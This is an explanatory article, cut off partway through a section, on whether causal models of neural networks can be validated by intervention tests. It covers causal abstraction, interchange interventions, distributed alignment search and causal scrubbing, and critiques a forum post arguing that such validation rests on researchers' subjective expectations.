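# Can causal models of neural networks be validated without researchers checking them against their own expectations?

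## What a causal model of a neural network is and how it is tested

A causal model of a neural network is a small set of named variables, with rules linking them, that researchers propose as a description of how the network turns inputs into outputs. Researchers build these models as part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. The mathematics comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal system accurately summarizes a complicated one. Researchers test a proposed model by changing values inside the network and comparing the outcome with the model's prediction. Whether such tests are sufficient is disputed. According to a 2026 forum post, only people can validate such a model, by comparing its variables with what they expected.

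### Layers and activations

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights set during training and adds up the products. Usually it then applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative results with zero. The resulting list goes to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations, and a single position in the list is a neuron. In a language model, the input is text split into pieces called tokens. Each token has its own list of activations at every layer, and the final output is a probability for each possible next token. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 12 layers and 768 activations per token at each layer.

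Neurons are often poor units of explanation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods, explains that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also study directions, which are weighted combinations of activations, such as 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's. Several directions together span a subspace, which can represent a quantity that no single neuron represents.

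### Causal models and interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a rule for each that gives its value from the values of the others. A variable's direct causes are the variables its rule actually depends on. Input variables have no causes inside the model, and some authors call them exogenous because their values come from outside it. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule, and leaves the other rules unchanged.

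A trained network already meets this definition. Its activations are the variables, the arithmetic of each layer supplies the rules, and the input is the outside variable. The input determines every later value, including a chatbot's probabilities for its next word, though the word itself may then be drawn at random. Ordinary step-by-step algorithms also fit the definition, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) builds on this point. Researchers can therefore compare a network with an algorithm, because both are causal models.

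In medicine or economics, people have to infer causes from partial observations. A neural network is a closed system in which researchers can observe and manipulate everything, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Anyone who has the weights already has a complete and correct causal model of the network. But that model has far too many variables for anybody to learn much from it, so researchers look for a smaller one.

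### The abstraction map and the consistency condition

The small model is the high-level model, H, and the network is the low-level model, L. To claim that H describes L, researchers have to specify an abstraction map, τ. It assigns each variable of H a part of the network and a function that turns the activations there into a value of the variable. The map leaves out the parts of the network that match no variable.

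The task determines part of the map between the causal model and the network. If a network adds numbers, its builders know which input vector stands for 3 and how to read off the answer. The entries for the intermediate variables are uncertain. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) treat these entries as something to discover and verify by experiment.

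The test of the whole claim is a consistency condition. Papers write it in slightly different notations, but it comes to this:

τ( L(x; i) ) = H( τ(x); ω(i) )

Here L(x; i) is the complete state of the network when it runs on input x under intervention i, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the high-level model. To compute the left side, we intervene on the network and then translate the result into high-level values. To compute the right side, we translate the input first and then intervene on the high-level model. H is a causal abstraction of L under that map if the two sides are exactly equal for every input and every network intervention that has a high-level counterpart.

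Without interventions, the condition requires only that the two models agree on ordinary runs. This is a weak requirement because infinitely many algorithms compute any given function.

### The addition example

Geiger, Lu and colleagues introduced a now-standard example in 2021, and the numbers used here come from a Stanford AI Lab blog post that works through it. A network takes in three numbers and always returns their correct sum. Its one hidden layer has three states, L1, L2 and L3. The task is to find out how the network computes the sum.

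The proposed high-level model adds the first two numbers into an intermediate variable S1, keeps the third number in a variable w, and adds the two:

S1 = x + y, w = z, S2 = S1 + w

The proposed abstraction map places S1 at L3 and w at L1. A rival model that adds the second and third numbers first would give the same sum for every input, so ordinary testing cannot tell the two models apart. An interchange intervention can, because it sets a variable during a run on one input (the base) to the value that the variable takes on another input (the source).

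With [1, 3, 5] as the base input, the high-level model has S1 = 4 and outputs 9. With [4, 5, 6] as the source input, it has S1 = 9 and outputs 15. Setting S1 to 9 in the base run, while w stays at 5, changes the output to 9 + 5 = 14. The experimenter then makes the matching change in the network by running it on [4, 5, 6], recording the activation at L3, and overwriting L3 with that activation during a run on [1, 3, 5]. If L3 holds S1, the network must return 14 instead of 9.

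A result of 14 is evidence for the claim, but only from one pair of inputs. It also leaves open whether L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers or holds the two numbers separately, to be added later. Moving 4 and 5 separately leads to the same result as moving their sum, 9, and the results would also match for every other pair of inputs.

If the network still returns 9, the claim about L3 fails. S1 differs between the two runs, so the swap would have changed the answer if L3 held S1 and S1 reached the output only through L3. S1 may still exist at another location, or a second copy elsewhere may have kept the answer the same. Mueller and colleagues note that parts of a language model sometimes compensate when researchers disable another part.

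A result of 11 is more informative than 9 because it shows that the swap had an effect. L3 therefore plays a part in the calculation, but not the part it would play if it held S1. Since 11 = 1 + 5 + 5, the network behaved as if only the second number had been copied from the source. This refutes the claim that L3 holds S1 and suggests that it holds y instead. The rival model, in which L3 holds y + z, predicts 1 + 11 = 12.

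A swap that should leave the output unchanged is also a test. With [2, 2, 8] as the source, S1 is 4, as in the base run, so the output should stay at 9. If the swapped location held only the second number, the output would be 8.

The theory does not specify which interventions to run. Researchers favour interchange interventions because an arbitrary number written into L3 might be one that no input ever produces, and then nobody could say which value of S1 it stood for. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) likewise suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only values that arise in the model. Using only these values also removes the need to decode L3 by hand. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues fill in the intermediate part of the map by running both models on the same input and pairing the resulting values. For example, L3's activation on [4,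 5, 6] is paired with S1 = 9 because S1 is 9 on that input. If two inputs produce the same activation at L3 but different values of S1, the pairing is contradictory and the proposed abstraction fails.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

If each of the three numbers is a whole number from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source inputs. Agreement on all the pairs would establish that L3 plays the role of S1. Networks trained on hard tasks rarely reach perfect agreement, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. A made-up batch of five interventions shows how IIA is calculated.

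| Base | Source | S1 from source | High-level model returns | Network returns | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 5] | [4, 5, 6] | 9 | 14 | 14 | yes |
| [4, 5, 6] | [1, 3, 5] | 4 | 10 | 10 | yes |
| [2, 2, 7] | [6, 1, 3] | 7 | 14 | 14 | yes |
| [8, 1, 2] | [3, 3, 9] | 6 | 8 | 11 | no |
| [7, 2, 1] | [2, 6, 8] | 8 | 9 | 9 | yes |

Four of the five agree, so the IIA is 4/5, or 80%. In the fourth row the network returned the ordinary sum of its base input, as if there had been no intervention on L3. The network's ordinary accuracy is still 100%, because it gets every sum right without interventions. Geiger and colleagues observe that a batch in which base and source were always the same input would measure only this ordinary accuracy. The IIA therefore depends on which pairs are in the batch. It also needs to be compared with chance, which is about 50% for a task with two equally common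 answers and much lower for sums.

### Activation patching

Copying activations from one run into another is also called activation patching. Researchers often patch without a high-level model. They measure the indirect effect of the patched part, meaning how much the output changes, and infer from it that the part matters for the behaviour. Some set the activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, instead of to its value on a source input.

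In the addition example, a patch that changes the output from 9 to 11 shows that L3 affects the output. The high-level model predicts a specific number other than 11, so the same result counts as a failure when tested against that model. Both kinds of experiment differ from probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a quantity out of the activations. A probe can succeed by reading information that the network never uses, and Geiger and colleagues built a simple network in which this happens.

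### Distributed alignment search

The addition example has three hidden states to check. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups, and the variable may not sit in any group of neurons at all. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a tiny network that computes "and". It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has two hidden neurons:

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2, h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

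The network outputs "true" when h1 + h2 is above 1.8, which happens only for [1, 1]. If the claim is that h1 holds the first input, the high-level model predicts "true" for base [0, 1] and source [1, 1]. But with h1 = 0.60 from the source and h2 = 0.94 from the base, the sum is 1.54 and the network outputs "false", so the claim fails. It fails because of the choice of axes, since the weights only rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees. When the hidden activations are rotated back by 20 degrees, the first new coordinate is exactly the first input. If we swap that coordinate and rotate the result forward again, the network outputs "true".

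Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically. The researchers choose a high-level model, a layer and a number of dimensions k for the variable, and the search starts from some rotation of the layer's activations. For each pair of base and source inputs, it rotates both sets of activations, copies k coordinates from source to base, reverses the rotation and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the high-level model's prediction and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed. The rotation is the alignment map, an invertible change of coordinates inside the larger abstraction map. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as a form of activation patching in transformed coordinates.

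Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried distributed alignment search (DAS) on a small network trained to detect when two pairs of objects are either both equal or both unequal. Their high-level model had one variable for whether the objects in the first pair were equal and another for the second pair. DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% in the first layer, compared with 60% for a brute-force search over groups of neurons. These are the best of three runs, scored on the data used for the search. A model whose single variable was the identity of the first object stayed near 50%, which is chance.

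They also tested whether the location stores the relation itself or the separate values that the relation is computed from, which a result of 14 leaves open in the addition example. They searched within the subspace already found for the identity of the first object and again scored about 50%, so the network seems to store the equality itself. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another gave the opposite result. DAS found a subspace that behaved perfectly as "this word entails that word", but the second search split it almost completely into the identities of the two words, so an IIA of 100% does not show whether a subspace stores a relation or the separate values.

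Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, also tested the addition example on a real language model. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then ran DAS at each of its 12 layers for seven high-level models. Up to layer 4, the models that represent a single number separately scored high, so GPT-2 had not yet added any numbers. By layer 11, only the full sum remained. In between, the model that adds the first two numbers first did better than the models that start with either of the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and the third number is not yet available when it reaches the second. But even that model was only partly accurate in these layers, and Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the layers represent different quantities for different inputs.

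The seventh model, whose only intermediate variable is the complete sum, scored 100% at every layer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because copying over everything that matters for the answer makes the network return the source's answer, whatever algorithm it uses. A high IIA is informative only when the high-level model is specific enough that it could have failed the test.

### What people supply

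A proposal of this kind has three parts: the network, the high-level model and the abstraction map. Only the network exists at the start. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues described a process of formulating a hypothesis, drawing on linguistics and cognitive science, then searching the network for a place for each of its variables, and finally verifying the result with interchange interventions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order "what-then-where".

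DAS automates much of the search for where a network represents a causal model's variables. People still choose the layer, the inputs and the kind of transformation the search may use, and in the original version they also had to find the number of dimensions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a successor, Boundless DAS, that learns that number too. Some limits on the search have to remain, because an abstraction map of unrestricted complexity can make one network fit many different models.

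Deciding what to look for has proved harder to automate. Mueller and colleagues note that searches such as DAS need a clear causal hypothesis beforehand, and that researchers can't learn from a poor score how the hypothesis is wrong. They give the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. One group of researchers expected it to track black and white pieces. Another group later found that it tracks "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", with the labels switching every turn. An alignment search with black and white as its variables would have scored only the first hypothesis, and a researcher would still have had to think of the second.

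## The argument that validation rests on researchers' expectations

People have to think of the variables in a high-level model before anyone can test it. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* (2026), a post on an AI forum, argues that people also have to judge whether the model is correct, because no formal procedure can do that for them. David Reber apparently wrote the post. It presents RATE, a 2025 method for measuring how features of a text affect its score from a reward model (a model that rates a chatbot's answers), as its author's own work, and Reber is the first author of RATE. In other forum comments, Reber says he is in Victor Veitch's lab at the University of Chicago, and Veitch is a co-author of RATE.

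### The five steps

Reber writes in essay form and does not number his steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. Causal inference presupposes defined variables. Without them, nobody can draw a causal diagram or ask what would have happened under a different treatment.
2. The formalism does not supply the definitions of the variables and cannot validate them.
3. Each choice of variables opens a different space of hypotheses, and researchers learn nothing about the hypotheses outside the space they chose.
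4. Only a person who inspects examples can tell whether a variable means what researchers claim it means.
5. Therefore, only people can validate a causal model of a language model, by checking whether the variables' values and relations match what they expected.

Step 1 is hard to dispute, since a causal model is by definition a set of variables with rules. Much of step 2 is equally hard to dispute, because the consistency condition of causal abstraction takes a high-level model and an abstraction map as given, and somebody has to write both down.

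Reber illustrates step 3 with two variables, "helpfulness" and "answering the user's request without increasing the provider's legal liability." A chatbot that suggests a drug dose when a user asks for one might score high on the first and low on the second, so a claim that some part of a network controls helpfulness is two claims, and a researcher who tests one learns little about the other. The Othello network is a similar case. Step 3 therefore means that a successful test can't rule out a better model that nobody thought of, but it is no reason to doubt the test's result.

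The argument depends most on step 4, which has the least support. Reber defends it mainly with a challenge, asking whether any procedure validates an intervention without a human judging what the result means. He also lists interventions that researchers misread and later reinterpreted. Finally, he notes that researchers disagree over whether the unit of causal analysis in written chains of reasoning should be the token, the sentence or the reasoning step, and he thinks only a human can settle this, by looking at examples. The list is good evidence that researchers misread their own experiments, but it doesn't follow that people would have caught the errors by inspecting more examples.

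The conclusion is also broader than the steps before it, because steps 1 to 4 concern only what the variables mean, while step 5 also covers the relations between them. Reber writes that "we can only assess whether our causal models are correct by looking at them". But in the addition example, the high-level model predicts an output of 14 after the swap, and a computer can compare 14 with the network's output, so looking at the model is not the only way to assess it. The comparison uses the model's prediction, which may differ from what the researcher expected. Reber accepts something close to this elsewhere in the post, where he recommends fixing the variables, stating the assumptions precisely and then falsifying whatever one can.

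### Hernán on undefined interventions

Reber takes his first precedent from epidemiology. Hernán (2016), in *Does water kill?*, reviews a condition called consistency, which has to hold before scientists can interpret a number from a study as a causal effect. In symbols:

if A = a, then Y = Yᵃ

Here A is the treatment that a person actually received and Y is their outcome. Yᵃ is the outcome they would have had if somebody had assigned them treatment a. The condition makes sense only if "treatment a" is specific enough for Yᵃ to have a single value.

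Body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, fails this requirement. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes an earlier paper by Hernán and Taubman on this problem. In an observational study, nobody knows how each person came to have a BMI of 20, so the outcome "at a BMI of 20" is too vague to compare with anything. One person may have exercised and another had liposuction, with different effects on how long they live. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, which defends Hernán and Taubman, adds that losing weight from the waist and from the hips seem to have different consequences. On his website, Hernán gives "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" as a question that people take for granted but that is not a good scientific one. He also writes that researchers need subject knowledge to ask causal questions as well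 as to answer them, which is close to Reber's second step.

*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that if every cause needs a specified intervention, then obesity, high blood pressure and genes such as BRCA1 no longer count as causes, and epidemiologists can study only interventions. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models, criticized Hernán and Taubman on his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015), and again in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*. He treats the effect of obesity as whatever follows from holding that variable constant in the causal model, which is well defined even if nobody names a way to change a person's weight. VanderWeele (2018) proposes a less demanding version of Hernán's requirement, in which researchers need to specify an intervention only in enough detail that a unique outcome, or a unique distribution of outcomes,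 follows from it.

An intervention on a network's activations meets VanderWeele's requirement. If a researcher writes particular numbers into L3 during a run on [1, 3, 5], the weights determine the output. Interventions on high-level variables are vaguer. Reber asks what the well-defined intervention is when someone claims that an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) makes a language model truthful. A researcher could set the head's activations to zero, copy them from another prompt or add a fixed list of numbers to them. Each of these might count as changing "truthfulness", and each might affect the answers differently, just as exercise and liposuction have different effects.

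Causal abstraction can address this problem in a way that epidemiology cannot. The abstraction map must specify which network interventions count as setting the high-level variable to a given value. Suppose two different interventions both count as setting "truthful" to 1, but the chatbot answers the same question correctly after one and incorrectly after the other. The high-level model makes a single prediction for both, so at least one result contradicts it and the consistency condition fails. Researchers can run this check because they can rerun the same input as often as they like, whereas epidemiologists cannot rerun a patient's life. Step 2 is therefore too strong as Reber states it. The formalism cannot supply a variable, but once researchers have specified a map, a mechanical test can reject a variable for being ambiguous.

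People still decide which effects the test should cover. Dong proposes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. Two interventions on the variable "truthful" could produce all the same factual answers but in different tones. Whether that makes the variable ambiguous depends on whether the researcher's question includes tone.

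### Whether a deterministic network is a causal model

In a footnote, Reber raises a more basic doubt. He writes that structural causal models require exogenous noise (random influences from outside the model), but neural networks compute deterministically. He argues that without an extension of the theory, there is no proper causal model at the level of the network, so it is unclear what a high-level model is an abstraction of.

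The definition that Geiger and colleagues use does not require noise, and a network meets it with the input as its outside variable. In medicine, the outside variables stand for everything the researcher did not measure, so it is natural to treat them as random. With a network, the researcher knows the input exactly, but can still draw inputs at random to get probabilities. For example, if x and y are each drawn at random from the whole numbers 0 to 9, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, so S1 = 9 has a probability of 10%.

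*Causal Models with Constraints* by Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), the extension that Reber cites, deals with variables that are linked by definition instead of by cause, not with noise. Total cholesterol, for example, is made up of two kinds of cholesterol, so nobody can set all three independently. The same problem arises in a network if one variable is a neuron's activation and another is a direction made of 0.6 times that neuron plus 0.8 times its neighbour, because a researcher can't set both neurons and the direction independently. Researchers have to avoid such combinations when they choose variables.

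### Freedman and John Snow's fieldwork

The other precedent comes from the statistician Freedman. *Statistical Models and Shoe Leather* (1991) argues that statistical technique can seldom replace good design, relevant data and the testing of predictions. Freedman criticizes the use of regression, which estimates how strongly one variable is associated with another while adjusting for the rest. He observes that to set up a regression, researchers already need a theory that specifies the variables, their causal connections and the form of the equations. Such a theory rarely exists in the social sciences, so arguments based on regression tend to be circular.

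One of his examples is a 1980 study which linked asbestos fibres in drinking water to lung cancer across 722 census tracts around San Francisco. The result for white men was highly statistically significant. But the researchers had no data on smoking, which changes lung cancer rates by a factor of ten or more, and used socioeconomic status in its place. They reported that a hundredfold increase in fibres multiplied the risk by only about 1.05. Reber worries about this kind of error, in which a variable does not measure what the argument needs it to measure and the significance test does not reveal the problem.

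Freedman's model of good practice is John Snow, the doctor who showed in the 1850s that cholera spreads through water. Two companies supplied water to the same streets of south London, and neighbouring houses often had different suppliers. The Lambeth company had moved its intake upstream of the main sewage outlets, while the Southwark and Vauxhall company still took in water below them. Both served rich and poor households. This gave Snow a natural experiment on about 300,000 people, but he had to find out which company supplied each house where someone had died. Cholera killed 315 people per 10,000 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall and 37 per 10,000 supplied by Lambeth. Coleman, in *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow’s 1854 South London ‘Grand Experiment’*, applies present-day methods to the same evidence and supports Snow's conclusion.

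Reber wants researchers who study language models to do the same kind of fieldwork, checking sample by sample whether their variables mean what they claim. The comparison supports his demand for careful measurement more than it supports step 5. Snow recorded each house's water supplier, which another investigator could also have found out, rather than checking whether his values looked right to him. The deaths could have turned out equally common among both companies' customers. Most of his contemporaries expected a different answer because they believed that poisonous particles in the air caused the disease.

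Freedman also describes how he would validate a model without relying on prior theory. He would treat it as a black box and test whether it predicts new phenomena and the results of interventions. By that standard, whether a model passes does not depend on whether people find it sensible. So Freedman is a good authority for steps 1 and 2, but he would not have accepted a match with the researcher's expectations as validation.

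Two quotations in the post do not come from the sources a reader would assume. Freedman's remark about the desire "to substitute intellectual capital for labor" is not in the 1991 paper. Freedman's editors trace it to a 2003 paper (*Statistical Models and Causal Inference*, 2009). The phrase "pervasive and perverse", which Reber credits to those editors, comes from Reading the Markets' *Statistical models and shoe leather* (2010), a blogger's review of their book.

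### Four meanings of "subjective"

The argument is persuasive partly because of the word "subjective", which can mean at least four things: that a person chose the variable, that a person checks it, that people disagree about it, or that nothing could show them wrong.

Snow chose to record water suppliers, whereas someone who blamed bad air might have recorded the smell of each street. But once he had made that choice, the number of deaths among Lambeth's customers did not depend on him. Steps 1 to 3 give good support to the claim that validation rests on researchers' expectations in this sense, because every variable in a high-level model comes from a person or from a search that a person designed.

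It is also true that people check variables in most current practice, but step 4 is the stronger claim that they must, and Reber offers no proof of it. Even where people do the checking, their expectations need not affect the result. For example, a nurse checking a thermometer gets the same reading whether or not she expected a fever.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as helpful and whether a token or a sentence is the right unit of reasoning. Reber would need a further argument to conclude from this that there is no right answer, since people disagreed about cholera in 1854 and one side was wrong.

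The five steps don't support the last meaning, that no evidence could show a researcher wrong about a variable. That meaning also contradicts Reber's own advice, which makes sense only if checking samples can reveal mistakes. He wants researchers to publish their labelling procedures, and he suggests that anyone who disagrees with a definition should audit a hundred samples and refine it.

### Renaming "truthful" as "confident"

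Reber is partly right but overstates his case, as an example shows. Suppose a chatbot either answers a question outright or adds a warning that it may be wrong. A researcher proposes a high-level model with one intermediate variable, T. If T = 1, the chatbot answers outright, and if T = 0, it adds the warning. The researcher calls T "truthful" and locates it at a direction in layer 12. In 920 of 1,000 interchange interventions, the chatbot does what the high-level model predicts, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 92%.

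The researcher now renames T "confident" and leaves everything else the same, including T's value on each question, the rule for the output and the direction in layer 12. The consistency condition contains values and functions but no names, so each of the 1,000 comparisons has the same result and the IIA is still 92%. It would also be 92% if the variable were called "blue". Reber is therefore right at least that no intervention score can validate a name.

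Redefining a variable is different from renaming it. Suppose "truthful" means the chatbot's answer matches a reference book, and "confident" means the network gives its answer a probability above 90%. The two definitions agree on only some questions.

| Question | T as "truthful" | T as "confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact, correct answer at high probability | 1 | 1 |
| Obscure fact, wrong guess at low probability | 0 | 0 |
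| Common misconception, wrong answer at high probability | 0 | 1 |
| Obscure fact, correct guess at low probability | 1 | 0 |

If the researcher tests only questions like those in the top two rows, the definitions give identical values and scores. They differ on common misconceptions. Suppose the base input is an obscure question with a wrong guess and the source input is a common misconception. If T means "truthful", it stays at 0 after the swap and the model predicts a warning. If T means "confident", it changes to 1 and the model predicts an outright answer. The researcher can observe which response the chatbot gives without consulting their intuitions.

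Researchers can therefore use interventions to decide between two definitions that give different values on some of the test inputs, but not between two names for the same values. A researcher who never suspected that T might be confidence would also probably not have thought of trying misconceptions.

### Variables with a formula and variables without one

How much this matters depends on the variable. In the addition example, S1 is the sum of the first two inputs, so a computer can calculate its value for all 1,000 inputs without anyone looking at an example. If somebody renamed S1 "the carry digit", the intervention scores would stay the same, but simple arithmetic would expose the mistake. On [4, 5, 6], the total is 15, so the carry digit is 1, while S1 is 9. A person chose to look for S1, and someone may check that the code is correct, but nobody has to compare S1's values with an expectation.

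Truthfulness has no such formula. A statement about a shop's opening hours may have been true last year and false today. A sentence can be literally true and still mislead readers, and a line in a short story may be neither truthful nor untruthful. Different ways of handling these cases give the variable different values.

A researcher can remove the uncertainty by setting T to 1 whenever the answer matches an entry in a particular file. A computer can then calculate T as easily as S1. But step 4 still seems right about whether matching the file is what people mean by truthfulness, because only someone who understands the word can answer that. Whether the researcher needs that answer depends on the claim. Interventions can test "This direction carries the result of a comparison with the file" without it. The claim "This direction makes the chatbot truthful" also depends on what "truthful"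 means, and other people are more likely to care about this claim.

### Unsupervised learning

A commenter on the post asked whether unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns in unlabelled data, could provide a fully objective framework, but suggested that scientists still choose the data and the algorithm, even if without much thought. Reber agreed that unsupervised learning only moves the subjectivity elsewhere. Such methods still need a way of representing the input and some constraint on the variables they find, such as statistical independence or a measure of distance. He argued that people can only tell whether the constraint is reasonable by looking at the results on examples where they already know what looks right.

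People do choose the constraints, but the phrase about what looks right covers two different situations. Researchers can calculate the correct value of x + y for an addition network, so a method that recovers it has passed a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. With "truthfulness", they may know only what seems right to them.

Reber also replies, on mathematical grounds, that observational data alone almost never determine what would happen under an intervention, so unsupervised methods cannot recover a causal model from such data without further assumptions. This limitation matters a great deal in epidemiology but much less for neural networks, where researchers can carry out the interventions.

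He is equally sceptical of causal representation learning, a field that tries to discover causal variables from raw data. In earlier forum comments, Reber had recommended it as the field where academics were already studying causality without predefined variables. In the post he says it does not help, because its methods still assume some structure in advance, namely that the causal diagram belongs to a certain family.

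### Plausible and faithful explanations

Reber regards inspection by people as the best check available. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, come close to the opposite view. They distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which correctly describe how the model reaches its answer, and they advise researchers to keep human judgements of quality out of any test of faithfulness. They argue that people cannot recognize a faithful explanation by looking at it, because they would have to know already how the network works, and then they would not need the explanation. People can rate only plausibility, and a network may compute its answers in a way that no person would find natural.

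The addition example shows how inspection could mislead. If L3 holds the first two numbers separately, a researcher who believes it holds their sum can check hundreds of examples, such as S1 = 9 next to [4, 5, 6], and find nothing wrong, because the researcher's own formula produced every value. The same risk exists with the Othello network. Most people would describe the board in terms of black and white, so someone who judged the two hypotheses by how natural they sounded might well have preferred the wrong one.

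The disagreement is partly about what people are supposed to judge. Suppose a high-level model has a variable for whether a message is polite. People who speak the language can judge which messages are polite, even if they know nothing about neural networks, and it is hard to see who else could. Jacovi and Goldberg object to a different judgment, made when the same people look at the finished model and decide that the network probably uses politeness because that seems sensible. Reber's fourth step is about the labels, and his fifth extends it to the whole model. If a hundred raters agree that a message is polite, their agreement supports the label, but it is no evidence that the network's reply depends on politeness. If researchers swap the supposed politeness variable and the reply does not change as predicted, that counts against the model, however sensible the raters found it.

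## What intervention tests can settle once the variables are fixed

Once researchers have written down a high-level model, an abstraction map and a set of interventions, a computer can run the interventions, compare the outcomes with the model's predictions, calculate a margin of error and sort the inputs into those where the model holds and those where it fails. People still decide what counts as agreement, which cases to test and what score is high enough.

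### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, was an early attempt to take researchers' judgement out of validation. Redwood objected that people had to understand both an explanation and the network in depth, then rely on their judgement to evaluate the explanation. It wanted an automatic check, like the tests programmers run on software.

To state a hypothesis, researchers match parts of the network to the variables of a high-level model and treat every other part as irrelevant. A program then works out which activations it can swap without changing the network's behaviour if the hypothesis is true, and makes all of these swaps at once. In the addition example, the hypothesis is that L3 holds x + y, L1 holds z and L2 doesn't matter. For the input [1, 3, 5], whose answer is 9, the program could proceed as follows:

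1. It picks a random input with the same value of S1, such as [2, 2, 8], as the source for L3.
2. The rule for S1 doesn't use the third number, so the program replaces the 8 with a third number from another random input, such as 1, and computes L3 from [2, 2, 1].
3. It takes L1 from a random input whose third number is 5, such as [7, 0, 5].
4. It takes L2 from any input at all.
5. It computes the network's output from these three activations, and the answer should still be 9.

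The program repeats this for many inputs and averages the loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct answer a lower probability. To put the result on a scale, Redwood compares it with the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers among the inputs:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

A hypothesis recovers 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged, and 0% if the scrubbed network does no better than the original network does on shuffled answers.

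Redwood applied the method to a small network that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced, such as "(())", or unbalanced, such as "())(". The hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the string starts with "(" and has equal numbers of each symbol, and a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The most detailed version also specified how the heads get this information. For that version, the shuffled loss was 4.30, the scrubbed loss 1.22 and the original loss 0.0003, so it recovered 3.08/4.30, or 72%. Less detailed versions recovered 84% and 88%, because they permitted fewer swaps.

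It is hard to tell whether 72% is good. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of only 0.57, less than half that of the scrubbed network. But the scrubbed network classified 82% of the strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would be correct for only 74%. The scrubbed network does worse on loss but better on accuracy because the network is very confident, and the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A co-author at Redwood Research wrote a few months later that he had wrongly thought he knew how to interpret such numbers. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but he could not say whether the lower scores meant "mostly right" or "basically wrong".

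### What a pass in causal scrubbing fails to rule out

Causal scrubbing uses only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, whereas researchers can use an interchange intervention to test a prediction of a new answer. A hypothesis tested by causal scrubbing therefore has to specify which inputs share a value of S1, but not what that value is. A variable equal to twice S1 would permit the same swaps and get the same score. So would any variable perfectly correlated with the right one on the test data, as "confident" might be with "truthful".

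A hypothesis can also pass an intervention test because its errors help the network. Suppose a network plays a game in which it can either guess whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1, with even odds of being right, or skip the round and score 0. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The network guesses in easy rounds and skips hard ones, so it averages 0.25 points per round if the two kinds are equally common.

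Now suppose the hypothesis falsely claims that the network gives the correct answer in hard rounds. If the correct answer to a hard round is 1, the program may replace that round with any other in which, according to the hypothesis, the network answers 1. Half of these are easy rounds in which the network answered 1 by chance. The scrubbed network therefore answers half of the hard rounds correctly even though it can't solve them, and its average rises to about 2.6 points. An increase this large would make a researcher suspicious, but a smaller one could offset the drop caused by another mistake and leave a score near 100%.

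Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can accept hypotheses that are false or incomplete in important ways. To address this, Redwood proposes letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original left out something that matters. This would make the search for omissions depend less on the person who proposed the hypothesis, but Redwood had not worked out how to combine two hypotheses that divide the network into incompatible parts.

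### Margins of error for a score

Any score from a sample of interventions also has a margin of error, which researchers often leave out. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a way to calculate it. Researchers first have to state what the score is an average of:

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

X is an input drawn at random from a stated distribution, and I is an intervention drawn from another. Y is the result of one test, on a scale from 0 to 1. For IIA, Y is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Researchers estimate θ, the average of Y over both full distributions, from n tests.

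If they fix n in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality tells them how many tests they need. To be within ε of θ with a probability of at least 1 − δ, they need

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

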